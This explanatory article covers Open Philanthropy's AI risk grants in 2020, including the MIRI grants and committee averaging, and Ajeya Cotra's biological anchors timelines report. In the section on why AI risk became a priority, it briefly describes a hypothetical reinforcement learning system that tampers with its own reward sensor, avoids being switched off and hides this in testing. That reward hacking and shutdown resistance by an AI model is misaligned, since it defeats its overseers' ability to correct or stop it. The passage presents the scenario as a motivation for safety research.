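# Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants and AI timelines research in 2020

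## Open Philanthropy and its view of AI risk before 2020

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organization that advised Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, on how to give away their fortune. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Among other causes, it funded work on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do harm on a global scale, and by 2020 it was among the largest funders of that work. Its researchers were also writing long reports on when such AI might arrive. These forecasts mattered to the grants because the case for spending heavily on AI risk relied on a belief about timing that the organization had held since 2016 but had never fully argued in public.

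### Who paid and who decided

Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. In 2011 GiveWell set up a research arm, GiveWell Labs, in partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. The partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it became a separate company in June 2017. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) attributed the separation to a difference in purpose. GiveWell looked for charities with strong evidence behind them and advised donors of every size, while Open Philanthropy served a few very rich donors and was comfortable making debatable judgment calls.

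The new company was a limited liability company, so its backers could not take a tax deduction for its running costs, but its staff could recommend investments and gifts to advocacy groups as well as ordinary charitable grants. It employed the researchers but did not pay out grants itself, which is why almost all its announcements used the word "recommended". Staff investigated an organization and proposed a sum, and the money then came from Good Ventures or from a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity whose holder suggests where the gifts go.

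In practice, recommending a grant was close to making it. Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied largely on Open Philanthropy's staff, according to LittleSis, an online database of ties among influential people and organizations. Tuna and Moskovitz also sat on Open Philanthropy's five-member board of managers, with Karnofsky, Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger. Many people call Open Philanthropy a foundation, which is legally imprecise but gives a fair idea of where the decisions took shape. In 2019 it recommended more than $200 million across all its causes, in 311 grants, with a staff of just over 40.

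### Betting on hits

In its April 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, Open Philanthropy said it was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It aimed to maximize expected value, meaning the good a grant would do in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome. By this measure, a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths is equal to a $1 million grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Open Philanthropy argued that a portfolio of mostly failed projects could still do very well, because a few past gifts had enormous effects. Its examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which helped start the Green Revolution.

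Staff therefore did not insist on strong evidence before funding something, defer to expert consensus, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. They argued for a grant in an internal paper, which other staff turned into a public page after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. The essay conceded that outsiders would often see speculation, thin evidence and a circle of friends who reinforced one another's opinions, and would sometimes be right. Its remedies were to disclose personal ties to decision-makers and to seek out the best counterarguments.

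The policy is easier to defend for a portfolio than for any one cause. A venture capitalist learns within several years which companies made money, but a funder trying to make a catastrophe less likely may never learn whether it succeeded, and a string of disappointing grants would look much the same whether the bet was good or bad. In Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the present version of the policy, the organization acknowledges that its models and intuitions err more often toward optimism, which can be a practical reason to prefer the safer option.

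### Transformative AI and the 2016 forecast

The foundation called the technology it worried about "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation, later tightened this to software with an impact on the world's course at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's, and Muehlhauser adopted her version in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*.

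Because the definition turns on effects, it does not require a machine that thinks like a person or can do everything a person can. Karnofsky's more detailed version listed three ways to qualify:

- AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- They could perform, at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
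- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main driver of the transition.

On May 6, 2016, Karnofsky wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). He called this figure moderately robust, meaning he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would arrive at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. These minimums don't imply a date by which transformative AI becomes more likely than not, and Karnofsky thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was over a century away.

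Karnofsky had three kinds of evidence. The first was surveys of AI researchers. The one he considered most useful was published by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2014. Its respondents put a 10% chance on machines being able to do most human jobs by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). He gave this limited weight because he believed the respondents were answering off the cuff. He gave little more weight to the second kind, estimates of when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. The foundation's researchers returned to this line of reasoning in far more detail in 2020.

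A long series of conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, influenced him most. With three other early-career researchers, they were drafting a list of the core open problems in AI, which were kinds of human reasoning that machines could not do. The list did not look especially long. None of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error, and several might be solved by further work on deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks that had recently transformed image and speech recognition. Taken together, the group's estimates implied a chance of 10% or more within 20 years.

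Karnofsky did not expect to convince many readers, because his three advisers were close friends, junior in their field and not a representative sample, and most of the conversations were undocumented. To show that his probability estimate was meaningful, he wrote that a longer or more varied list of open problems would have lowered it, and he gave 5% or less to other bold predictions over the same 20 years, such as meat from stem cells competing with ordinary meat. Readers in 2016 could check the surveys and hardware trends, which he trusted least, but the evidence he trusted most existed mainly in private conversations.

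### Why AI risk became a priority

Open Philanthropy judged causes on importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether money could make a difference). In May 2016, Karnofsky assessed AI on all three criteria in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He announced that it would be a major priority that year and would get more senior staff time than any other focus area.

Karnofsky considered AI risk important because of the scale of the possible harm. He expected AI to be good for the world on balance, but he saw two ways it could lead to global catastrophe. Authoritarian governments, terrorist groups or others might misuse it, or there might be an accident in which a capable system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. He illustrated the second with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a numerical reward. A system that learned well enough, with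 enough access to the world, could tamper with its own reward sensor so that it always read the maximum, and then avoid being switched off. Testing might not reveal this behavior. He did not think such accidents very likely overall, since he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes were high enough that even a modest probability mattered.

Few people were working on AI risk. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a preliminary survey of the field, listed two small institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each with an annual budget of about $1 million, and a couple of newer groups. Elon Musk had funded most of a three-year grant program, to which Open Philanthropy also contributed, but by then he was putting his effort into OpenAI, a new nonprofit AI laboratory.

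Karnofsky's main doubt about work on AI risk had long been its tractability. He used to think that early technical work would be useless by the time it was needed, because future AI would be built so differently. The 20-year forecast weakened that objection, because transformative AI that arrived by 2036 might well resemble the systems of 2016. The forecast also made the matter urgent, because he argued that donors are at their best when they support the slow growth of a research field, and 20 years is not long for that. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was negligible, AI risk would still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

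Karnofsky himself raised some of the objections to the plan. Talk of AI catastrophe could feed alarmist press coverage and lead to premature regulation, which he thought would probably do harm. His advisers and the effective altruism community, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, might be an echo chamber. To test the second worry, the foundation asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside its circle, and 25 agreed. They were less skeptical than staff had expected. But a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be hostile declined, so the sample was probably biased in the plan's favor.

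### The first large AI grants

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It hoped that an academic center would help establish AI safety as a research field. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined the laboratory's board. A grant of $55 million over five years followed in January 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which studies what new technologies mean for national security. The three grants total about $90 million, in a field whose two established institutes had been operating on a combined $2 million or so a year. The foundation also supported MIRI, which would be the largest recipient of its AI funding in 2020.

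### Dividing money between worldviews

Open Philanthropy had to weigh AI risk against very different causes, such as malaria prevention and the treatment of farm animals. It sorted its causes partly by time horizon. It judged long-termist grants by how well they improved civilization's long-run prospects, and near-termist grants by benefits that someone could in principle observe within a few decades. If a funder compares both kinds on one scale, long-termist grants tend to receive all the funding, because so many people may live in the future. Open Philanthropy's January 2018 update on priorities gave a stylized example in which a donor puts 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but B's best opportunities, if B is right, are 1,000 times as good. A simple expected value calculation then favors B by 250 to 1, even though the donor thinks B is probably wrong.

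The foundation did not want to rely entirely on that sort of arithmetic. In Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, the funders describe their alternative, which was to split the money into "buckets", imagine each as a person with different values, and let each spend its share according to those values. The buckets could also make deals. Before anyone knew which causes would be promising, a long-termist and a near-termist might have agreed that whoever found unusually good opportunities should get more, and the foundation could honor such a deal after the fact.

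The long-termist bucket's claim to a larger share depended partly on AI timelines. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if its views on transformative AI were right, the present was "something of an outlier" in the chance it offered to influence the long-term future, which supported a larger share. If transformative AI was a century off, that part of the claim would weaken, and there would be less reason to spend soon. But pandemics also threatened the long-term future, and in the update Open Philanthropy allowed that some work against global catastrophes might be justified on near-termist grounds alone, because it could save the lives of people already born.

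Tentatively, more than half of all available capital would probably go to long-termist giving and about 10% to GiveWell-style "straightforward charity", though Good Ventures' funders would make the final decision. At least one outside donor also supported the long-termist giving. In November 2019, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, agreed to provide about $5 million a year for it initially.

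### Worldview investigations

By then a great deal of money depended on beliefs that few people outside the foundation had been able to examine. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced a new research function, "worldview investigations", to address this. Its staff would identify debatable beliefs that drove the choice of causes, study the arguments on each side, and write them up for outsiders to understand and criticize. His example was the belief in a nontrivial likelihood of transformative AI by 2036, the same date that the 2016 forecast implied. He said the work would be worthwhile whether it changed the foundation's views or its critics'. Nick Beckstead led it at first, and the foundation hoped to have fairly thorough papers on one or two such beliefs by 2020.

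The work went slowly. A year later, Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that it had been significantly harder than expected, even though he had expected it to be hard. The questions spanned several academic fields and didn't fit the methods of any of them, so an analyst had to learn multiple large literatures without hope of becoming expert in any, and had to keep deciding which sub-questions to study in depth. The closest thing to a finished public product was a report on which beings matter morally. Hiring was also difficult, and the team had gained one person, Tom Davidson.

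The team therefore narrowed its work from a number of questions about AI risk to one, whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. Answering it meant testing a belief the foundation already acted on, which is a more limited task than forecasting from scratch. Karnofsky still called the answer crucial for dividing funds between long-termist and near-termist giving and for choosing among long-termist causes. By early 2020, three drafts on different aspects of the question were in relatively late stages, and the foundation hoped to finish them that year.

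## The grants of 2020: MIRI, other technical research and AI governance

While its researchers worked on those drafts, Open Philanthropy kept funding AI work based on the 2016 forecast. Its database lists about $16 million in AI grants dated 2020. Nearly half of that money went to MIRI, which the foundation had supported for four years while doubting the value of its research.

### Four grants to MIRI

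MIRI is a research group that works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their designers want. In 2020 it was based in Berkeley, California. MIRI described its goal as understanding how to "aim" future general-purpose AI systems at known goals, and it pursued this mainly through mathematics and computer science theory.

Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI in 2016, granting it $500,000 despite strong reservations. It was not convinced that MIRI's approach to AI safety was valuable compared with others, and found the technical quality of MIRI's output hard to judge. It also worried that a larger grant would look like an endorsement, since it had made few AI grants by then.

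In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. The main reason was a highly regarded machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less about the signal a grant to MIRI would send. Its technical advisers' opinions still left it skeptical of MIRI's research on balance. But it now thought there was a robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, which was enough to justify the grant under its hits-based approach to giving.

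A third grant, made in February 2019 and topped up that November, came to $2,652,500 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. In February 2020, the foundation recommended $7,703,750, more than the three earlier grants combined. MIRI called this its largest grant to date. Together with about $1.06 million still due from 2019, it gave MIRI $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. All four grants were general support, which MIRI could spend on any of its work. A separate $150,000 paid for a project to retrain people for AI safety research.

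Open Philanthropy published little to justify the 2020 grant. It wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups. It had written the same in 2019, so its last new argument dated from 2017. That argument relied on MIRI's published work on logical induction. By 2020, MIRI's largest effort was a different line of research, begun in 2017 and mostly kept private, so outsiders could not tell whether the reviewer's praise for logical induction also applied to it.

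### How the committee set the sum

The figure of $7,703,750 came from the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who set grant sizes for several of the foundation's largest grantees in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, a page last updated in September 2019, describes the procedure. Members read materials from the organizations and met to discuss them, including how much more money each organization could use. Each member then divided a set budget among the grantees and could save part of it for later, and the foundation averaged the results.

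An invented example shows the effect. Suppose three members have $10 million to divide between organizations A and B:

| | Organization A | Organization B | Saved for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | $6 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Second member | $0 | $8 million | $2 million |
| Third member | $0 | $7 million | $3 million |
| Average (the decision) | $2 million | $6 million | $2 million |

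Majority rule would give A nothing, because two of the three members would not fund it at all, but averaging gives it $2 million because one member strongly supports it. The foundation wanted this result, since a committee that needed consensus would tend to reject the unusual bets that hits-based giving is supposed to make. Averaging probably also explains why some grants, such as MIRI's, were not round sums.

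The drawback of averaging is that no member has to think the resulting amount is right. Each member could defend a personal allocation, but the foundation published only the final figure on the grant page, without the votes or the reasons for them. It had hoped that involving more people would create more points of accountability, and perhaps it did within the organization.

Open Philanthropy said it was trying this because it had found it hard to understand each grantee's strengths and weaknesses well enough to oversee them as closely as it thought it should, given how much of their funding it provided. It also said that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations had been deeper than they were. A donor who saw Open Philanthropy covering 60% of MIRI's budget could easily have made that mistake.

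The committee also decided the size of two smaller AI grants in 2020, to the research organization Ought and to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Together the three grants came to about $9.7 million, over 60% of the year's AI grant money. The foundation discontinued the committee in February 2022 and handed its role to two of its grantmaking teams.

### Ben Delo's share

When MIRI announced the grant, it said about $6.24 million came from the foundation's main funders and $1.46 million from Ben Delo, the BitMEX co-founder who had agreed to help pay for long-termist giving. Ought (2020) likewise attributed $260,000 of its money to him.

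Open Philanthropy dropped its partnership with Delo after he faced legal charges, and later said it had never received any funding from him. It had already told a few grantees that he was contributing, but Moskovitz and Tuna covered the whole amount, and MIRI received the full sum.

Good Ventures' records still show the original split. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists the grant at $6,243,750, exactly $1.46 million less than Open Philanthropy's figure. For Ought, Good Ventures lists $1,333,333 and Open Philanthropy lists $1,593,333. Both gaps are Delo's supposed share. A total for the year based on Good Ventures' entries will therefore be $1.72 million too low from these two grants alone.

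### What became of MIRI's research

Ten months after the grant, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The research had sought new foundations for AI that people could align. These foundations would not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn. Soares meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep the research as their main project. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

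Timelines were part of the reason for stopping. Soares thought the field faced a deadline, and that the project was moving too slowly given when he and his colleagues thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. He argued that if work is going slowly enough, it is better to give up and look for something with a real chance of being ready in time.

Some of the affected staff left MIRI, while others tried to rescue the project or turned to new experiments. MIRI also continued other research and singled out two public results: Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a new way to model an agent and its environment; and Vanessa Kosoy's work on "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because it had moved staff out of Berkeley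 during the COVID-19 pandemic. It held no formal winter fundraiser, citing its strong existing support and unsettled plans.

One failed project did not make the grant a mistake by hits-based standards, and because the grant was general support, MIRI could abandon the project and spend the rest of the money on other work. But MIRI kept so much of the work private that outsiders could not judge which of Soares's explanations was right, which limited what other researchers could learn from the project.

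### The other grants

The other grants were much smaller. The amounts in the table below include later revisions. Where the month is unclear from the listings, the table gives the likely range.

| Recipient | Amount | Month in 2020 | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Technical research* | | | | |
| Ought | $1,593,333 | January | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Johns Hopkins University | $55,000 | March | Support for Jared Kaplan and Brice Ménard | Open Philanthropy |
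| Open Phil AI Fellowship | About $2,300,000 | May | Five years of support for 10 PhD students | Good Ventures |
| University of Toronto | $520,000 | December | Four years of research on understanding, predicting and controlling machine learning systems | Good Ventures |
| *Governance and forecasting* | | | | |
| WestExec | $540,000 | February | Report on testing deep learning systems for the US Department of Defense | Open Philanthropy |
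| Wilson Center | $368,440 | February | Two years of AI policy seminars | Good Ventures |
| AI policy scholarships | $593,540 | February or March | Study and training for policy careers | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | $450,000 | May | Visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc | Good Ventures |
| Wilson Center | $496,540 | June | Additional seminars | Good Ventures |
| Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation | $67,000 | September | Planning for projects on AI accident risk | Open Philanthropy |
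| Center for Strategic and International Studies | $118,307 | September or October | Planning for projects on AI accident risk | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for a New American Security | $116,744 | October | AI and security projects | Good Ventures |
| Center for a New American Security | $24,350 | October | AI governance projects | Good Ventures |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | $550,688 | November | Research on trends in AI and computing | Good Ventures |
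| AI Impacts | $50,000 | November | General support | Good Ventures |

Ought studied "factored cognition", which means splitting a hard question into parts that separate people or machines can work on. This is relevant to alignment because if AI systems produce work too complex for anyone to check directly, people will need some way to evaluate it piece by piece. In early 2020 Ought was testing such methods on a small scale, mostly with human experts. Open Philanthropy supplied about two-thirds of the $3.8 million that Ought announced that February, including money from a grant the previous November.

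For the AI Fellowship, Open Philanthropy picked 10 students from more than 380 applicants. It judged applicants on academic and technical ability, careful reasoning and interest in the long-term effects of AI, and let the fellows decide what research would be most valuable. Some were already working on questions related to safety. Dan Hendrycks, at Berkeley, was measuring how models behave in situations unlike their training and designing tests of their alignment with human values. Ethan Perez, at New York University, wanted learning algorithms that could eventually answer questions people cannot.

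Other fellows worked on general machine learning. Cody Coleman, at Stanford, was trying to reduce the cost of producing state-of-the-art models, which could bring transformative AI closer. The fellowship makes more sense as a bet on what its members would choose to do later than as payment for their projects in 2020. By December, Chris Maddison, an earlier fellow, was a professor at Toronto and led the research that the foundation funded there.

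### Governance grants and "sign uncertainty"

Luke Muehlhauser handled many of the governance grants. On December 8, 2020, he published the foundation's first substantial account of its goals for them. He listed 14 grants from that year that he thought went almost entirely (more than 90%) to AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how AI affects society. The amounts now listed for these grants add up to about $3.4 million, less than half of the MIRI grant. For 2019 he listed only one such grant, the $55 million for CSET. He explained that spending in the area varied widely from year to year, depending on staff time and the opportunities that arose.

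He also said that he had met what he called "sign uncertainty", where a funder does not know whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, more often in governance than in technical research. Tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give the lead to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum by speeding up economic growth, or it might leave too little time to prepare for transformative AI.

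Muehlhauser worked out the cost of this with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

The second has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing equally large harm:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

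The second grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but each unit of expected benefit costs twice as much. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the expected benefit would be zero. Hits-based giving can therefore work even if many grants achieve nothing, but not if nearly as many do harm.

This helps explain why the foundation spent so little on pushing for particular laws. It preferred to fund research into which goals would help, training for people who might work on them, and advice for governments. The Wilson Center, a nonpartisan forum in Washington, ran seminars for congressional and executive branch staff. The autumn grants to Stanford and the Center for Strategic and International Studies paid only for exploring possible projects on AI accidents in the context of technological competition between countries. Longterm Wiki's *Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel LLC — AI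 Accident Risk and Technology* records a $25,000 contract with a consulting firm for similar work. Stanford's planning grant led to a $365,361 grant to study hypothetical scenarios involving AI and strategic stability.

In a few cases Muehlhauser was confident enough that a specific goal would do more good than harm to fund work toward it. One such goal was better assurance, meaning stronger grounds for believing that an AI system will work as intended. Besides the WestExec contract, the foundation gave $30,751 to the RAND Corporation for exploratory research by Andrew Lohn on assurance methods, and $15,000 to Lohn himself for a paper on the robustness of machine learning in safety-critical systems. A skeptic could object that better testing might encourage a military to deploy AI sooner. Muehlhauser listed the WestExec report and Lohn's paper among the work he had found helpful, but he presumed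 that each item on the list had improved the odds of a good outcome only very slightly, typically with some doubt about whether it had helped or harmed.

The MIT grant was the most closely related to the foundation's own forecasting. Neil Thompson's group was to collect data on how much computation machine learning methods used, estimate the cost of deep learning projects, and study how better algorithms affect economic growth. Cotra's timelines report depended on similar quantities.

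### Adding up the year

The MIRI grant, the 15 grants in the table and seven smaller AI entries, the smallest of which was $370 for a workshop, total about $15.7 million. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Standards* mentions another grant from January 2020, which brings the total to roughly $16 million. That was at most about 8% of the foundation's giving in 2020, a small share for a cause it had treated as a major priority since 2016.

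The total is uncertain, partly because the foundation later revised its entries. It first listed the MIT grant at $275,344 and doubled it in October 2021, and it changed the WestExec figure three times. It also listed some AI spending under other categories. Longterm Wiki records a $176,000 grant in November 2020 to the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with global catastrophic risks, to produce educational materials about AI risk. The foundation filed that grant under global catastrophic risks in general.

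The dates of the grants cause a larger problem. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky counted as 2020 progress the foundation's continued support for CSET and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, along with several grants for research on adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately altered inputs). The database dates those grants to early 2021, so 2020 looks busier in the annual review than in the database.

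The award date also doesn't show when the recipient spent the money. The MIRI grant covered two years, the Toronto grant four and the fellowship five. If the multi-year grants are spread evenly over their terms, the 2020 awards supplied about $9.4 million for their first year. By the same method, the 2019 grant to CSET supplied $11 million a year, so that one grant may have paid for more AI work in 2020 than all the new ones combined.

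## The biological anchors report and the other timelines drafts

The worldview investigations team had multiple drafts in progress at the start of 2020. Ajeya Cotra's came closest to giving a date for transformative AI. It estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford that much.

Earlier forecasters, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, asked when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become cheap, and tended to arrive at dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out much of the cost, because a computer that can run a brain-like program is not enough without the program itself. In machine learning, finding that program requires training, which can take vastly more computation than running it afterward.

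Cotra worked on the report from about May 2019 to July 2020. It grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei, who had also influenced the 2016 forecast, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In the report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra warned readers not to take it as representing either man's views. After an internal review, she posted it on the forum LessWrong on September 18, 2020. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described the numbers as "very much in flux," said they were not the foundation's institutional view, and asked people not to spread the main graphs on social media.

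The report, more than 200 pages long with its appendices, stayed a draft. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (Filan 2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*), Cotra said this was because she was burned out on the project and some people she respected worried that a polished, official version would encourage more investment in making AI powerful.

### Six ways to estimate the training compute

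Cotra defined transformative AI more concretely as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. She imagined a single trained model that could have this effect if people ran many copies of it, and estimated how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods.

Every estimate relies, directly or indirectly, on how much computing the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, another researcher at the foundation, investigated this in a separate 2020 report. The simplest version of his argument starts from the number of synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, each fires about once a second, and each firing might be equivalent to 1 to 10 FLOP. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match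 the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. The usual objection is that neurons do a lot of computation that a count of synapses misses. He looked at many possible sources of this extra computation and found most of them implausible.

Cotra derived six "biological anchors" from this figure. The lifetime anchor requires the least computation. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because machine learning systems needed far more experience than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on roughly 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading.

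The evolution anchor requires the most computation, because it assumes that AI developers must repeat the work of natural selection. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral animals were alive at any time, and that each had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, which performed 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The three neural network anchors lie between these extremes. They start from the size of the model and use this formula:

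training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, meaning the time it takes to process as much material as a person handles in a second (three or four words, for a language model).
- H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point.
- K × P^α is the number of data points. P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), while K and α are constants estimated from machine learning theory and past training runs.

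Cotra set F at 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's figure. Human designs are often about 100 times less efficient than nature's, but she thought a transformative model would need only a tenth as much computation because it could do without some human abilities. A model of this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, assuming the ratio of computation to parameters typical of existing networks.

The horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A language model's guess at the next word can be scored almost at once, but a model playing StarCraft might have to finish a ten-minute game before it can be scored. She suspected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably shaped that ability over many generations, so training it might require data points that each last months or years. Shorter data points might be enough if people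 rewarded good intermediate steps, or if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones.

In one of her illustrations, the horizons run from one second to a billion seconds in tenfold steps, and training devotes a fixed share of its data to the shortest, the same share of the remainder to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. Because the average varies so widely, she split the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year.

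The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but sets the parameter count at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than complete brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could search this way soon. If they could, training a model to pick up unfamiliar video games as fast as a person should have cost only $2 million to $3 million, and nobody had managed it. Under the ordinary neural network formula it would have cost about $200 million, which made the lack of success less surprising.

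Cotra then gave each anchor a weight, her probability that it best described the minimum training compute:

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | None | 10% |

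The lifetime median is higher than 10²⁷ because Cotra also ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used for its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and partly discounted amounts up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if a transformative model were already cheap to train, some company would probably have trained one, or at least made a lot of money from something close to it. People who expected transformative AI within five years or so objected that she trusted markets too much. She conceded to Filan that with minimal trust in markets and an expectation of sudden progress, her dates would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten.

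### The 10% kept in reserve

The last row of the table covers the possibility that even evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough. That could happen if existing training methods cannot produce a transformative model with any amount of computation, or if the brain does far more computing than Carlsmith thought.

Cotra kept this weight low because machine learning had already done much better than evolution on some skills. AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than her estimate for one second of evolutionary history, yet the system was clearly more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. Developers could also avoid some of evolution's inefficiencies, such as enormous populations and noisy tests of fitness. She thought a weight of 25% was also defensible, but did not see how anyone could defend 50% or more.

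The July 2020 text counted all of this 10% as no transformative AI before 2100. The version she described to Filan lowered it gradually to 3% by 2100, as a rough allowance for breakthroughs. Holding it at 10% would have reduced the chance of transformative AI this century from about 80% to 70%, with little effect on the probabilities for earlier dates.

### From training compute to a year

The second half of the model projects three trends. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report, sets them out:

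- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a ceiling that differs by anchor.
- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen roughly a millionfold.
- The most anyone will spend on a training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles about every two years, until it reaches 1% of the largest national economy.

In the spreadsheet Cotra used during her interview with Filan, spending doubled every two and a half years instead. She considered algorithmic progress the least well understood of the three trends, and said she had "basically nothing to go on" for its upper limits.

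The medium-horizon anchor shows how the parts fit together. Elsewhere in the report Cotra used values of 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, which give:

1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points

A horizon of 8.8 hours is about 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, so the training compute is:

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra's simulation drew the inputs from wide ranges instead of multiplying single values, and its median was somewhat lower, at 3 × 10³⁴. The table below starts from that median and her rough 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. For simplicity, it assumes that all three trends have a doubling or halving time of two and a half years, with no slowdown.

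| | 2025 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Largest training budget | $1 billion | $16 billion | $256 billion |
| FLOP that budget buys | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 2.6 × 10³¹ |
| FLOP required | 7.5 × 10³³ | 4.7 × 10³² | 2.9 × 10³¹ |

The two amounts meet in about 2045. In Cotra's version, the trends slow as they approach their ceilings, which would make the date somewhat later.

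The gap in this example shrinks eightfold every two and a half years, so a tenfold error in the required compute moves the date by less than three years. Starting from 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 3 × 10³⁴ would delay it by about two years. The model can therefore put much of its probability within a few decades even though its estimates of training compute span some 22 orders of magnitude.
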